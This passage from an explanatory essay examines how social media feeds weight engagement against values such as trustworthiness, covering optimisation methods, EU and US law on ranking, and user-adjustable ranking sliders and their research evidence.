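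Analysts often try to remove the units by setting the worst available score on each objective to 0 and the best to 1. The exchange rate then depends on which options are available. Among the three posts, trustworthiness ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, so a gain of 0.1 is worth 0.14 on the new scale. Adding a clickbait post with slightly more engagement than A and a trustworthiness of zero would reduce the value of that gain to 0.11, even if nobody would ever choose to show the post.

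Paparella and colleagues propose a formula that can give each user a separate ideal and measure how far the results fall from all of them, whereas most formulas compare averages over all users. In one test, they based part of each ideal on how much the person had chosen popular items in the past. Personal ideals sometimes led to a significantly different choice from the front. This is an improvement for people whose tastes are far from average, but it relies on revealed preferences, so someone who has only ever seen popular items may appear to want nothing else.

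A formula can still be useful if people agree on the formula, the scales and the reference point before they see the results. A company then can't pick whichever point makes this quarter's sales look best and justify it afterwards.

### Asking a person to compare outcomes

Another approach is to show someone possible outcomes and ask which are better. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, developed a method for this at Meta and Cornell University. They observe that decision-makers often can't write down a formula for what they want. Mapping the whole front would avoid the need for a formula, but would waste experiments on parts the decision-maker doesn't care about.

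The method learns a utility function, which gives each combination of outcomes a single number for how much the decision-maker values it. It works as follows:

1. The company runs a batch of experiments with different settings and records several outcomes for each.
2. A statistical model uses the results to predict the outcomes of settings that nobody has tried.
3. The software shows the decision-maker two sets of outcomes, which may be hypothetical, and asks which is better. For example, a data scientist might choose between a feed with more comments and one with fewer complaints.
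4. A second model updates its estimate of the utility function, and the software selects the next pair.
5. After a series of comparisons, the software uses both models to choose the next batch of experiments.
6. When all the rounds are over, the decision-maker sees the outcomes of every experiment and picks one.

The software selects the pair for which the better of the two options has the highest expected utility. Suppose outcome X almost certainly has a utility of 5 and outcome Z 5.5, but outcome Y is equally likely to have 2 or 8. Comparing X with Z would yield 5.5 and provide no new information. Comparing Y with Z has an expected value of 6.75, the average of 5.5 and 8, so the software asks about Y and Z. It also concentrates on outcomes that the company could probably achieve. Versions that asked about all imaginable outcomes tended to do worse because they used questions on impossible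 ones.

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems, including car designs with up to nine outcomes. They also simulated the decision-makers, making them choose the worse option 10 percent of the time to imitate human error. These simulated decision-makers answered 25 questions in each of three rounds. In the main tests, the method came closer than its rivals to the results of a search that knew the true utility function from the start. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch of experiments worked about as well, and would spare a busy person repeated interruptions. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo et al., 2025), a follow-up, extends learning from comparisons to problems with several objectives, also using simulated tests.

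These results show that the software can recover a stable utility function from a modest number of slightly unreliable answers, but not that real people have one. The tests used simulated decision-makers, which don't get tired, change their minds after seeing an example or give a different answer when someone rewords the question. The tests also didn't involve a live feed.

Still, comparisons have an advantage over asking for weights. A person who compares two sets of results can see the trade-off without knowing the scale of any score. A learned utility function can also capture diminishing returns, which a single weight can't.

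The data scientist in the example answers on the company's behalf. Outsiders could answer the same kind of question, and a public committee in the United States used pairwise comparisons when it set the weights for allocating donor lungs. But Meta's method assumes that all the answers come from one utility function. If two people with opposite values took turns, the software would treat their disagreement as error and produce a compromise that neither had chosen. A group would also need a rule for combining its members' answers.

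### What a front settles

A front can settle some arguments. A company has little excuse for keeping a setting, such as Facebook's old weight on angry reactions, when another gives users more reliable posts with no loss of engagement. A front also shows how much of one value is lost to gain more of another. Moving from A to B loses 1.33 units of engagement for each unit of trustworthiness gained, while moving from B to C loses only 0.75. Someone who thinks the first step is worthwhile has a strong reason to take the second, unless trustworthiness matters less once a post is fairly reliable.

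Someone who values engagement enough will prefer A, and nothing in the front makes that a mistake. The middle of a front moves when someone changes the scale or adds an extreme option, so being in the middle doesn't make a point reasonable, though people sometimes treat it that way. If trustworthiness is a duty, the right point may well be at one end.

The front changes with the list of objectives. Paparella, Di Palma and colleagues tested five algorithms on music data. When they measured accuracy, novelty and diversity, EASE had the best front, judged by hypervolume, and RP3β came fourth. When they measured accuracy and bias towards popular items instead, RP3β came first. A company that used the first list would probably have rejected the algorithm that did most for lesser-known musicians.

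Adding objectives doesn't simply solve this problem, because it can put more options on the front. B kept the earlier post with 0.4 on both objectives off the front. If the company also scores local relevance and that post comes top, it joins the front. With enough objectives, almost every option is best at something, so the front rules out very little.

The objectives can also be people's interests instead of company metrics. Zhang, Zhang and Friedman (2017) treat the benefit to each user as a separate objective. Their software starts from a shop's existing recommendations and looks for changes that help some users without hurting others. Few people would object to such changes, but the rule protects whatever users already have. If the old recommendations served one group far better than another, the rule would exclude any change that took something from the first group, however much it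 helped the second.

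## What EU and US law say about who may set a feed's weights

EU and US law both leave a feed's weights to the company that runs it. EU law makes platforms explain their ranking but doesn't make them publish the weights. X published its weights by choice, and Facebook's became public through a leak. In the United States, the Constitution protects at least some ranking as speech, which limits what a government can demand.

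### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) sets rules for online platforms. Four of its articles deal with ranking.

Article 27 covers all but the smallest platforms. A platform's terms and conditions must set out, in plain language, the "main parameters" of its recommender system and any options users have for changing them. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If there are several ways to order the posts, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control they can easily reach from the feed.

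Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. Meta offers a chronological feed, but the article doesn't require date order. A list of the day's most popular posts, identical for everyone, would also avoid profiling, though its designers would still have to decide how much weight to give comments relative to likes.

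Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, health and children, and to take reasonable and effective measures against them. The factors they must examine include the design of their recommender systems. According to Bekavac and Mayer, regulators can also demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic, and approved researchers can request non-public data. The DSA doesn't mention source code, but its article on researchers' access doesn't exclude it.

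None of these four articles requires a platform to publish numerical weights or to let users help set them. Article 27 requires a company to describe any options it offers, but not to create them, and Article 38 gives users a choice only between whole feeds. A user who wants personal recommendations that give more weight to trustworthiness has no right to them.

A description without numbers can fit very different feeds. Suppose one post scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for trustworthiness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. If engagement has a weight of 0.55 and trustworthiness 0.45, the second post ranks higher, by 0.635 to 0.585. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the first ranks higher, by 0.76 to 0.56. A company using either set of weights could truthfully write that engagement matters more than trustworthiness.

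Meta's public explanation of the Facebook feed, which groups the main prediction models by usefulness, has the same weakness. The grouping covers the criteria and gives a rough idea of their relative importance. But Article 27 also requires the reasons for that importance, and "useful" explains little unless readers know what the prediction is useful for. A prediction may help keep people on the app without helping Meta show them posts they are glad to have seen. Meta could also halve a weight without moving the prediction to another group, so regular readers of the page might never notice the change.

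Businesses that depend on rankings, such as hotel owners on a booking site, got a similar right earlier. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the EU's platform-to-business regulation had its own ranking rules, written purely to protect business users. Those rules also concerned disclosure.

### The Commission's cases against X, TikTok and Meta

The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the law, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). The legal journal eucrim reports that the breaches included a poor archive of advertisements and inadequate data access for researchers. The decision was not about how X ranks posts, but in January 2026 the Commission extended a separate part of its X investigation to the risks of the recommender system. Advanced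 Television's *EC probes Grok, X* reports that this includes the effects of X's move to a ranker based on Grok.

The case against TikTok has gone further. In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against its addictive design, including infinite scroll. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* reports that TikTok called them "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026). On 6 November the Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time on ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending videos about sadness or body image to people who have watched similar ones. The system treats watching and liking as signs of interest, so a long view raises the rank of similar videos whether the viewer enjoyed the video or was distressed by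 it. TikTok also rejected these findings. If the Commission confirms them, TikTok could face a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

TikTok's risk report shows how much Articles 34 and 35 leave to the company. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 edition. TikTok's main safeguard is its "dispersion models", which avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that could become harmful when repeated. These models constrain the feed, but TikTok doesn't say in the report how much repetition it tolerates, only that it adjusts its tolerance as new information arrives.

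TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. A better test would count how often users see runs of videos on one theme before and after TikTok tightens the limit. Regulators could ask for that figure without setting any weights themselves.

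In July 2026 the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, and listed highly personalized recommendations among the features that may encourage compulsive use. Its findings against Meta on 3 December concerned scam advertisements, not the ranking of posts.

### The Dutch case on keeping a chosen feed

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, got a feed changed sooner than the Commission did. Meta offered a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, but it was hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users closed them. Golunova (2025) recounts in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that the group and other European organizations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Bits of Freedom then sued in Amsterdam, asking for a quick ruling before the Dutch election that October.

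The District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025. It ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of a non-profiled feed when the user moves to another section or reopens the app, and to make the option easy to reach where it was not. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court treated the automatic reset as a dark pattern, a manipulative design that Article 25 of the DSA forbids.

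Meta had two weeks to comply but said it needed six to twelve months. An appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, so the redesign apparently took less time than it had said it needed.

On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld both orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days at €100,000 a day. Meta had dropped its objections to the finding that it broke the DSA, but only for this appeal, and planned to contest the finding in full proceedings. The judgment therefore settles less about the DSA than its outcome suggests. In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

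The orders cover only the Netherlands and protect a choice between feeds that Meta designed. Bits of Freedom also complained that the non-profiled version lacked important functions, but the courts did not rule on this because the group had not attached a claim to it. A company could therefore keep a legally required option unattractive. Even a good chronological feed may not undo the old ranking's influence, because in the 2023 experiment on X, people kept following the accounts the algorithmic feed had led them to.

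Fabbri asks whether people will use the extra control. The same question applies to the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. The Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Isola expects it to give people controls for switching off features such as autoplay. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. Some platforms already offer finer controls than the law requires, but a right that depends on changing a setting does little for people who never look at their settings.

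### Ranking as speech in the United States

American courts start from the company's freedom of speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts, after complaints that the platforms suppressed conservative views. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged both, and the Supreme Court ruled on them together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

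Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube to a newspaper's opinion pages. An editor expresses something by choosing and arranging other people's articles. In the majority's view, a platform does the same when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, so the First Amendment protects those choices. Texas wanted a better balance of opinions on the platforms, but Kagan wrote that a state may not override private speakers' choices in order to correct the mix of views.

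But the Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws might cover, such as direct messages. Three justices refused to treat the majority's discussion of feeds as binding.

In a footnote, the majority left open whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behaviour, without regard to any independent standards for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that it might not, because such a feed may not express any human judgement about what is worth saying.

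Most real feeds fall in between. When Facebook decided in 2018 to favour friends and family over public pages, it announced a view of what its feed was for, much as an editor might. LinkedIn's software searched for the weights that produced the most viral actions within two limits. People chose the target and the limits, but no employee had to believe the resulting weights were right. If choosing a target is enough to make a ranking expressive, the footnote excludes almost nothing. If a judgement about content is necessary, a company that optimizes only for clicks has a weaker claim to expression than one that tries to promote reliable news.

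In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech, they aren't covered by the law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. The court therefore let the mother of a girl who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" pursue part of her case. Companies that claim an editor's freedom to rank posts may have to accept more liability for what they recommend.

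### Can a state make platforms disclose their criteria?

Disclosure laws require companies to describe their ranking systems but don't regulate the ranking itself. One provision of the Texas law requires large platforms to publish information on how they use ranking algorithms. Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024, requires platforms to explain how they assess the quality of content and how those assessments affect what users see. It also requires them to disclose the results of product experiments. These results may be more useful to outsiders than the weights, because they show how a change affected people.

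Such laws raise a separate constitutional problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, states can require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the duty isn't unduly burdensome. In 2022 two appeals courts accepted general disclosure rules in the Florida and Texas laws on this basis. The Supreme Court later set aside both judgments, but it had agreed to review only one disclosure duty, which was to explain individual moderation decisions.

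A California law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on contested subjects. California settled with X in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

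Whether a law like Minnesota's survives a court challenge depends on which of these precedents the court finds closer. "A reply has ten times the weight of a like" is a fact about a product, as an ingredient list is. An explanation of what makes content good is closer to the opinions that California demanded. American states might therefore find it easier to require platforms to disclose their numerical weights than to give reasons for them, which is what Article 27 of the DSA requires instead.

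### A publisher's judgement or private power

The editorial argument is strongest against a government that wants to choose the weights. A ministry that could raise the weight on "trustworthy" news would have to define trustworthiness, and a governing party could use that definition against its critics. The DSA carries a similar risk. TikTok's videos about sadness are mostly legal and within the platform's rules, yet the Commission may conclude that the feed shows too many in a row. Limiting harmful repetition seems reasonable, but officials could do real damage if they used the same power on political posts they disliked. It would help if regulators had to publish the outcome they want, their evidence of harm and why a milder remedy would fail.

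The comparison with a newspaper is less convincing on scale and on the position of the people affected. A reader who dislikes one paper can buy another, but someone who leaves Facebook may lose touch with friends. A newspaper's front page is also the same for every reader, so critics can see what the editor chose, while nobody outside Facebook can see the billions of different feeds that its weights produce. Publishers and political parties also changed their posts to suit a formula that they had no part in writing and could not read. That looks like a form of government over other people's speech, and people subject to such rules can reasonably ask to see them and the reasons for them.

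A company can meet that request and keep its editorial freedom. After X publishes how much a reply counts, it still sets that weight and can change it at any time. The remaining objection is that officials could use a duty to explain to pressure companies, by threatening to investigate those whose reasons they dislike. That is a good reason to keep the duty narrow and the same for every large platform, but not a good reason for secrecy, because officials can also pressure a company in private, and then the public can't see which weights changed as a result.

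## Sliders that let users weight their own feeds

If each user could set the weights, a platform would not need to find one balance that suits everybody. EU law doesn't require platforms to allow this. Researchers have built feeds that work this way and tested whether people can steer them. Large platforms have also added controls, but most let users choose topics while the company still decides the trade-offs.

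### Nineteen values, nineteen sliders

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a ranker around the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values. Another team used the same list to find that X amplifies posts at odds with its users' values. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours such as caring and equality tend to go together and values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

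A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post with its images and links and scores it from 0 to 6 on every value. A score of 0 means that the post doesn't express the value or contradicts it. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, in steps of 0.25, and the ranker sorts posts by

score = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + w19·v19

where each v is the post's score on a value and each w is the user's weight for it. Suppose someone sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser scores 4 for caring and 0 for wealth, for a total of 4. A millionaire's post about giving to charity scores 5 for caring and 4 for wealth, for a total of 3. The fundraiser ranks higher although the other post expresses more caring.

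The researchers checked the model's labels against human ratings of 4,562 posts. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, and a typical individual rater differed by 1.07. The model is therefore about as reliable as a person, but an error of nearly a point can easily reverse the order of two posts.

The first experiment tested one value at a time. A browser extension collected posts from the "For You" feeds of 141 X users in the United States, who also filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. In each of four rounds, the researchers ranked about 270 of a person's collected posts by one of that person's most important values. They showed the top 20 next to the top 20 in X's order, without labels, and asked which feed contained more of the value. People chose correctly 76.1 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing,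 and 37 percent got all four rounds right, against 6 percent for guessing. They recognized a feed ranked by caring in 89.7 percent of trials, but one ranked by "interpersonal conformity", or avoiding upsetting others, in only 47.1 percent.

In the second experiment, 250 people moved the sliders themselves and watched their feed change. Depending on their group, they could adjust one slider, up to two, three, four or five, or all 19. They then had to identify which feed of new posts was ranked by their own settings. Those who had changed one value succeeded 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for those who had changed several. Most of the drop occurred when people changed more than one value, and changing additional values made little difference.

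Both figures are above chance, but they overstate how often people recognized their feed, because guessing alone is right half the time. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognize their feed, they recognized it in about 45 percent of trials with one value and 23 percent with several. Someone who balances several values may therefore often be unable to tell whether the ranker has followed their settings.

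Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much the new order differed from X's, using Kendall's tau. This is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Among people with all 19 sliders, the average was 0.06, which means the two rankings agreed on about 53 percent of pairs. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

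The researchers take this as a sign that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. Tau alone can't show that, since shuffling the posts at random would also give a value near zero. The recognition tests make chance an unlikely explanation, but they measured whether people could identify the new feed, not whether they preferred it. Each person also used it for only one session. And because X's ranker had already picked the posts, the sliders could only reorder them.

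### MySky's settings panel

People can use a simpler set of sliders on Bluesky, a social network where anyone can build a feed for others to use. In September 2026, Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, introduced MySky, a feed with a control panel that covers the whole ranking process. The feed had already been running as GreenEarth. In August, *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026) reported more than 60,000 daily users and explained that the name changed because people thought GreenEarth was a feed about climate change.

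The panel follows the same stages as most rankers. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show it with these settings:

| Stage | What the user can adjust | Setting shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | How far back to look | 7 days |
| Sources | People the user follows | 30% |
| Sources | Posts liked by those people | 20% |
| Sources | Authors and topics the user has liked | 25% |
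| Sources | Popular posts | 25% |
| Ranking | Engaging | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Constructive | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Politics | 1.0 |

The shares of the four sources add up to 100 percent, so raising one lowers the others. After ranking, MySky penalizes repeated authors and topics. A "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows where a post came from and how each part of the ranking affected its position.

The sliders for engaging and constructive posts let users set the relative weight of the two, but not decide what counts as constructive. *MySky*, which Stray wrote for the developers of the AT Protocol, Bluesky's underlying technology, lists reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect and a real attempt to communicate across differences as constructive. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) adds that anger and strong disagreement can qualify if they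 help people relate to each other. A user who thinks this definition favours a certain educated style of arguing can only turn the slider down.

Programmers have ways around this. The code is public, and Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, invites other builders to "steal" it. Running the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month, so the team also lets developers call its servers. The team plans to add a scorer that rates posts against a description in the user's own words, which would give ordinary users some control over the definitions too.

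### Topics are easier to change than trade-offs

Instagram has promoted its controls the most. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes "Your Algorithm", which began with short videos in the United States in December 2025 and covered the whole app in English by June 2026. Users see an AI-written summary of the topics they appear to like, and can type in what they want more or less of. Recommended posts carry labels such as "From Running". Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that the feed adjusted surprisingly quickly, although a skiing clip was tagged as snowboarding. It also reports that users can't ask for fewer ads.

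Someone who asks for more posts about running will see more of them, but Instagram still decides which ones come first. If it ranks an argument about shoes above a training plan because it predicts more comments, adding running as a topic doesn't change that. A topic control changes what the feed is about without changing how much weight engagement gets relative to other values.

Most of the controls on other platforms work in a similar way:

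| Service | Control | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | "Your Algorithm" | Topics |
| Threads | "Dear Algo" and custom feeds | Topics and people |
| TikTok | "Manage Topics" sliders | Topics, and the amount of AI-generated video |
| Pinterest | Switches for AI-generated images | Fewer such images in some categories |
| YouTube | "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" | Single videos and channels |
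| Instagram | Following feed | Personalized ranking on or off |
| MySky | Ranking sliders | The trade-off between engagement and constructiveness |

Meta's *User Control* lists the two Threads features. The controls for AI-generated material, which TikTok and Pinterest introduced in late 2025, come closer to offering a trade-off. A user who asks for less of this material may see fewer videos that the ranker expects to be popular and more that people made themselves. But neither company tells users how much of one they give up for the other.

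Switching to a chronological feed removes every weight at once. In December 2026, Instagram began offering US teenagers a feed of posts from accounts they follow, in date order. According to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026), this is part of a settlement in which Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over claims that it had failed to protect teenagers. Teenagers still cannot ask for recommendations that put less weight on comments.

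Figures on how many people use these controls are scarce. Stray and colleagues put the share of users at a few percent for most controls, and Instagram's announcement gives no numbers. A reporter at Social Media Today guessed that few people would refine their feeds by hand. MySky's 60,000 daily users chose a feed that has sliders, but some may never have moved one.

There is better evidence on whether controls work. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation used data from more than 22,000 volunteers to test YouTube's buttons. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11 percent. YouTube may have improved since then, but anyone who pressed "Not interested" and saw no change had good reason to stop trying.

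### The OECD's ranking without official weights

User-set weights have a longer history outside social media. In 2011 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, launched the Better Life Index, a website that compares about 40 countries on 11 topics such as housing, income, health and safety. The OECD published no official ranking because it did not want to declare how much income a clean environment is worth. Visitors rate each topic's importance from 0 to 5, and the site reorders the countries.

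The site divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings to get a weight. Someone who gives health a 5 and the other ten topics a 1 puts a third of the weight on health (5 out of 15). Someone who gives health a 5 and everything else a 4 puts only 11 percent on it (5 out of 45), though both people would say health matters most to them. A visitor who rates every topic 5 gets the same ranking as one who rates every topic 1.

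The index shows why letting people set their own weights is attractive. Two visitors who disagree about income and leisure don't have to settle on one set of weights, and both learn how their priorities affect the result. OECD researchers have also used the ratings to study what people care about, and found that visitors gave the most weight to health, education and life satisfaction. These visitors chose to use a website about well-being, so they may not be representative of their countries.

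The OECD still chose the 11 topics and the statistics behind them, and no weights can put a country first if another one beats it on every topic. The index is an easier case than a social media feed, though, because one visitor's ranking of Norway and Japan doesn't affect anyone else.

### The argument from user authority

The case for sliders starts from the idea that people have authority over their own attention. A feed takes up users' time and affects their mood and knowledge, so they have a stronger claim to set its priorities than an engineer who will never see it. Users also want different things for good reasons, and any single weight on trustworthiness would fail some of them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some users wanted to avoid unreliable posts entirely, while others wanted to see what their relatives were reading so they could talk to them about it.

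Sliders would also do well on some of the questions that help to judge a set of weights. Users would set the weights for their own feeds, and anyone who disliked the result could change it in seconds without petitioning a company, relying on a published standard or going to court.

This is a strong argument for giving people the choice, but a weaker one for thinking their choices could settle how feeds rank posts. That conclusion assumes that people use the sliders, understand them and know what they want, and that their choices affect only themselves.

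### Defaults decide for everyone else

If 3 percent of users move a slider, the designers' settings rank the feed for the other 97 percent. Bluesky had this problem early on. Its *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* announced a new standard feed because "defaults are still powerful", even though users could already choose from many custom feeds.

Some people who leave the sliders at their default have accepted it, but others don't know that the panel exists or don't have time to learn it. The company sees the same untouched slider in each case. DiResta and Kramer write that there is "no value-free algorithm in the first place", and this applies to MySky's default. Someone who never opens the panel gets equal weights for engagement and constructiveness because the developers thought that was a good place to start.

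Governments have begun to pay attention to who sets the default. Under the US settlement, parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account can make the chronological feed the default. Australia has drafted a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, warned that a chronological feed can reduce engagement by as much as 50 percent, sharply lowers satisfaction, and lets brands and publishers crowd out everyone else (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

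Constantin objects that the Australian bill is meant to lower engagement. That answers the warning about engagement but not the one about satisfaction, because a less satisfied user is worse off. Independent evidence is mixed. Guess and colleagues (2023), who worked with Meta on a large experiment during the 2020 US election, found that a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. The feed also showed them more political and untrustworthy content, but didn't significantly change how polarized they were. Turning ranking off is therefore a poor substitute for better weights. A prompt that offered two or three different balances would give people a more useful choice, though somebody would still have to decide what those balances were.

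### What a slider's number means

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, so in the formula that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used, someone who moves a single slider gets the same feed at 0.25 as at 1. People who could adjust only one value were therefore choosing just a value and a direction, although people tend to read a slider's position as a measurement.

With several sliders, the effect of a setting also depends on the posts available. A slider for achievement does nothing if no post expresses achievement. On X, pleasure and novelty were the strongest values, so a small negative weight on pleasure could rearrange much of the feed, while a large weight on a rare value might move only two or three posts. Values can also overlap. A post about helping refugees may score 5 for caring and 5 for equality, so a user who raises both sliders to 1 gives it 10 points, perhaps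 without meaning to count it twice.

MySky's default weights have a similar weakness. Setting both to 0.5 gives engagement and constructiveness equal influence only if their scores vary by about the same amount among the candidate posts.

People don't need to understand any of this if they can see what a slider does. In the second experiment, participants watched their own posts move as they changed the settings, which is much more informative than a number. A system could also ask users to choose between two versions of the feed and infer the weights from their choices, as researchers at Meta have done for experiments with several outcomes. That would suit people who know what they like when they see it, but it would take more of their time than a slider.

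### What people say they want and what they click

Sliders record what people say they want (stated preferences), while engagement weights rely on what their behavior suggests they want (revealed preferences). The two often conflict. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) showed a mock feed to Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. They recorded which posts participants engaged with and rated the quality of the sources using NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. Participants wanted high-quality content but often engaged with low-quality posts.

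Only 4 of the 38 people who reached this stage showed no such gap, and the researchers excluded them because they wanted to interview people who had one. The final sample of 20 is therefore useful for learning how people explain the gap, but not for estimating how common it is. Participants mostly blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement first while they cared about quality.

The researchers then asked participants to design a news feed for an imaginary person. The resulting feeds were more reliable and, in the participants' judgment, more satisfying than a feed built to maximize engagement. Participants weighed trustworthiness and diversity against what the imaginary reader would find entertaining and relevant, rather than simply picking the most accurate articles. Designing for someone else was meant to reduce the temptation to give respectable answers, but it may also have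 made restraint easier, since choosing serious news for another person takes less effort than reading it at the end of a working day.

People disagree about whether a ranker should follow a user's clicks or their slider settings when the two conflict. One view is that clicks are more reliable because they take time, whereas anyone can move a slider towards "learning" and feel better for it. The opposite view is that a click often shows only that a headline caught someone's eye, and that a setting chosen calmly is a better guide to what the person values. People also make calm decisions to limit their later impulses elsewhere, for instance by not keeping cigarettes in the house.

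The second view seems closer to the truth for posts that people regret having read, but a stated preference still isn't final. In the 19-value experiment, people's slider settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). Part of the mismatch is noise, and part may be reasonable, since a person can value tradition in family life and still not want to read about it every morning. Settings should be easy to revisit. If someone asks for long articles and then skips them all for a month, the platform could ask whether the setting is still right instead of silently adjusting the feed to match their clicks.

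The two kinds of preference also mix inside the ranker. A user may turn constructiveness up and engagement down, but the system still uses past clicks to predict engagement and select candidate posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also raise the possibility that an engagement model would learn from what people do on a re-ranked feed. The model might start to favour the values users had asked for if they enjoyed the feed, but it would learn to favour angry posts if users kept clicking on the few that remained.

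### Other people have a stake in the feed

Even if the sliders worked perfectly and every user knew what they wanted, a person could still ask for the posts that make political opponents look worst. Two projects give some idea of what such a feed does.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked people's X feeds without the company's help. A browser extension sent posts to a language model, which identified those that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic actions. The extension moved these posts down the feed in one experiment and up in another, and each experiment had a comparison group. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 people took part for ten days.

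Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing less of this material made their feelings more than two degrees warmer, and seeing more of it made them more than two degrees colder. The researchers detected no difference between the parties. Two degrees is a small change for one person, but it happened in ten days, and the researchers compare it to about three years of the average trend in the United States. They measured feelings during and just after the experiment, so the effect may fade, or it may build up in people who read such a feed for years.

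The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray helped to run, tested a wider range of ideas. Outside teams designed new ranking methods, and the organizers tried the winning ones on people's own Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, again through a browser extension. In a summary carried by AT Protocol, Stray says that feeds built to favour "bridging" posts, which communicate across differences, "measurably reduce affective polarization", or dislike of the other side, though a measurable effect may still be small. MySky's constructiveness score is based on this result, which is less likely to depend on one company's ranker because the methods ran on three platforms.

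In both projects, researchers rather than participants chose the ranking. People who would choose to see more hostile posts may already dislike the other party so much that the feed can hardly increase their dislike. The experiments also measured readers' feelings, while harm to others depends on what readers then do, such as how they vote, what they repost and how they treat a colleague from the other party.

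A defender of user authority could also point out that adults may buy a partisan newspaper every day, and that few people would want the state or the newsagent to stop them. This is a good argument against removing the sliders, but a weaker one for treating a user's choice as a private matter, because feeds affect what people write. Political parties made their posts more negative when they thought Facebook's ranking rewarded negativity. If a million users turn up outrage, writers have a reason to produce more of it, and some of it will reach people who turned it down.

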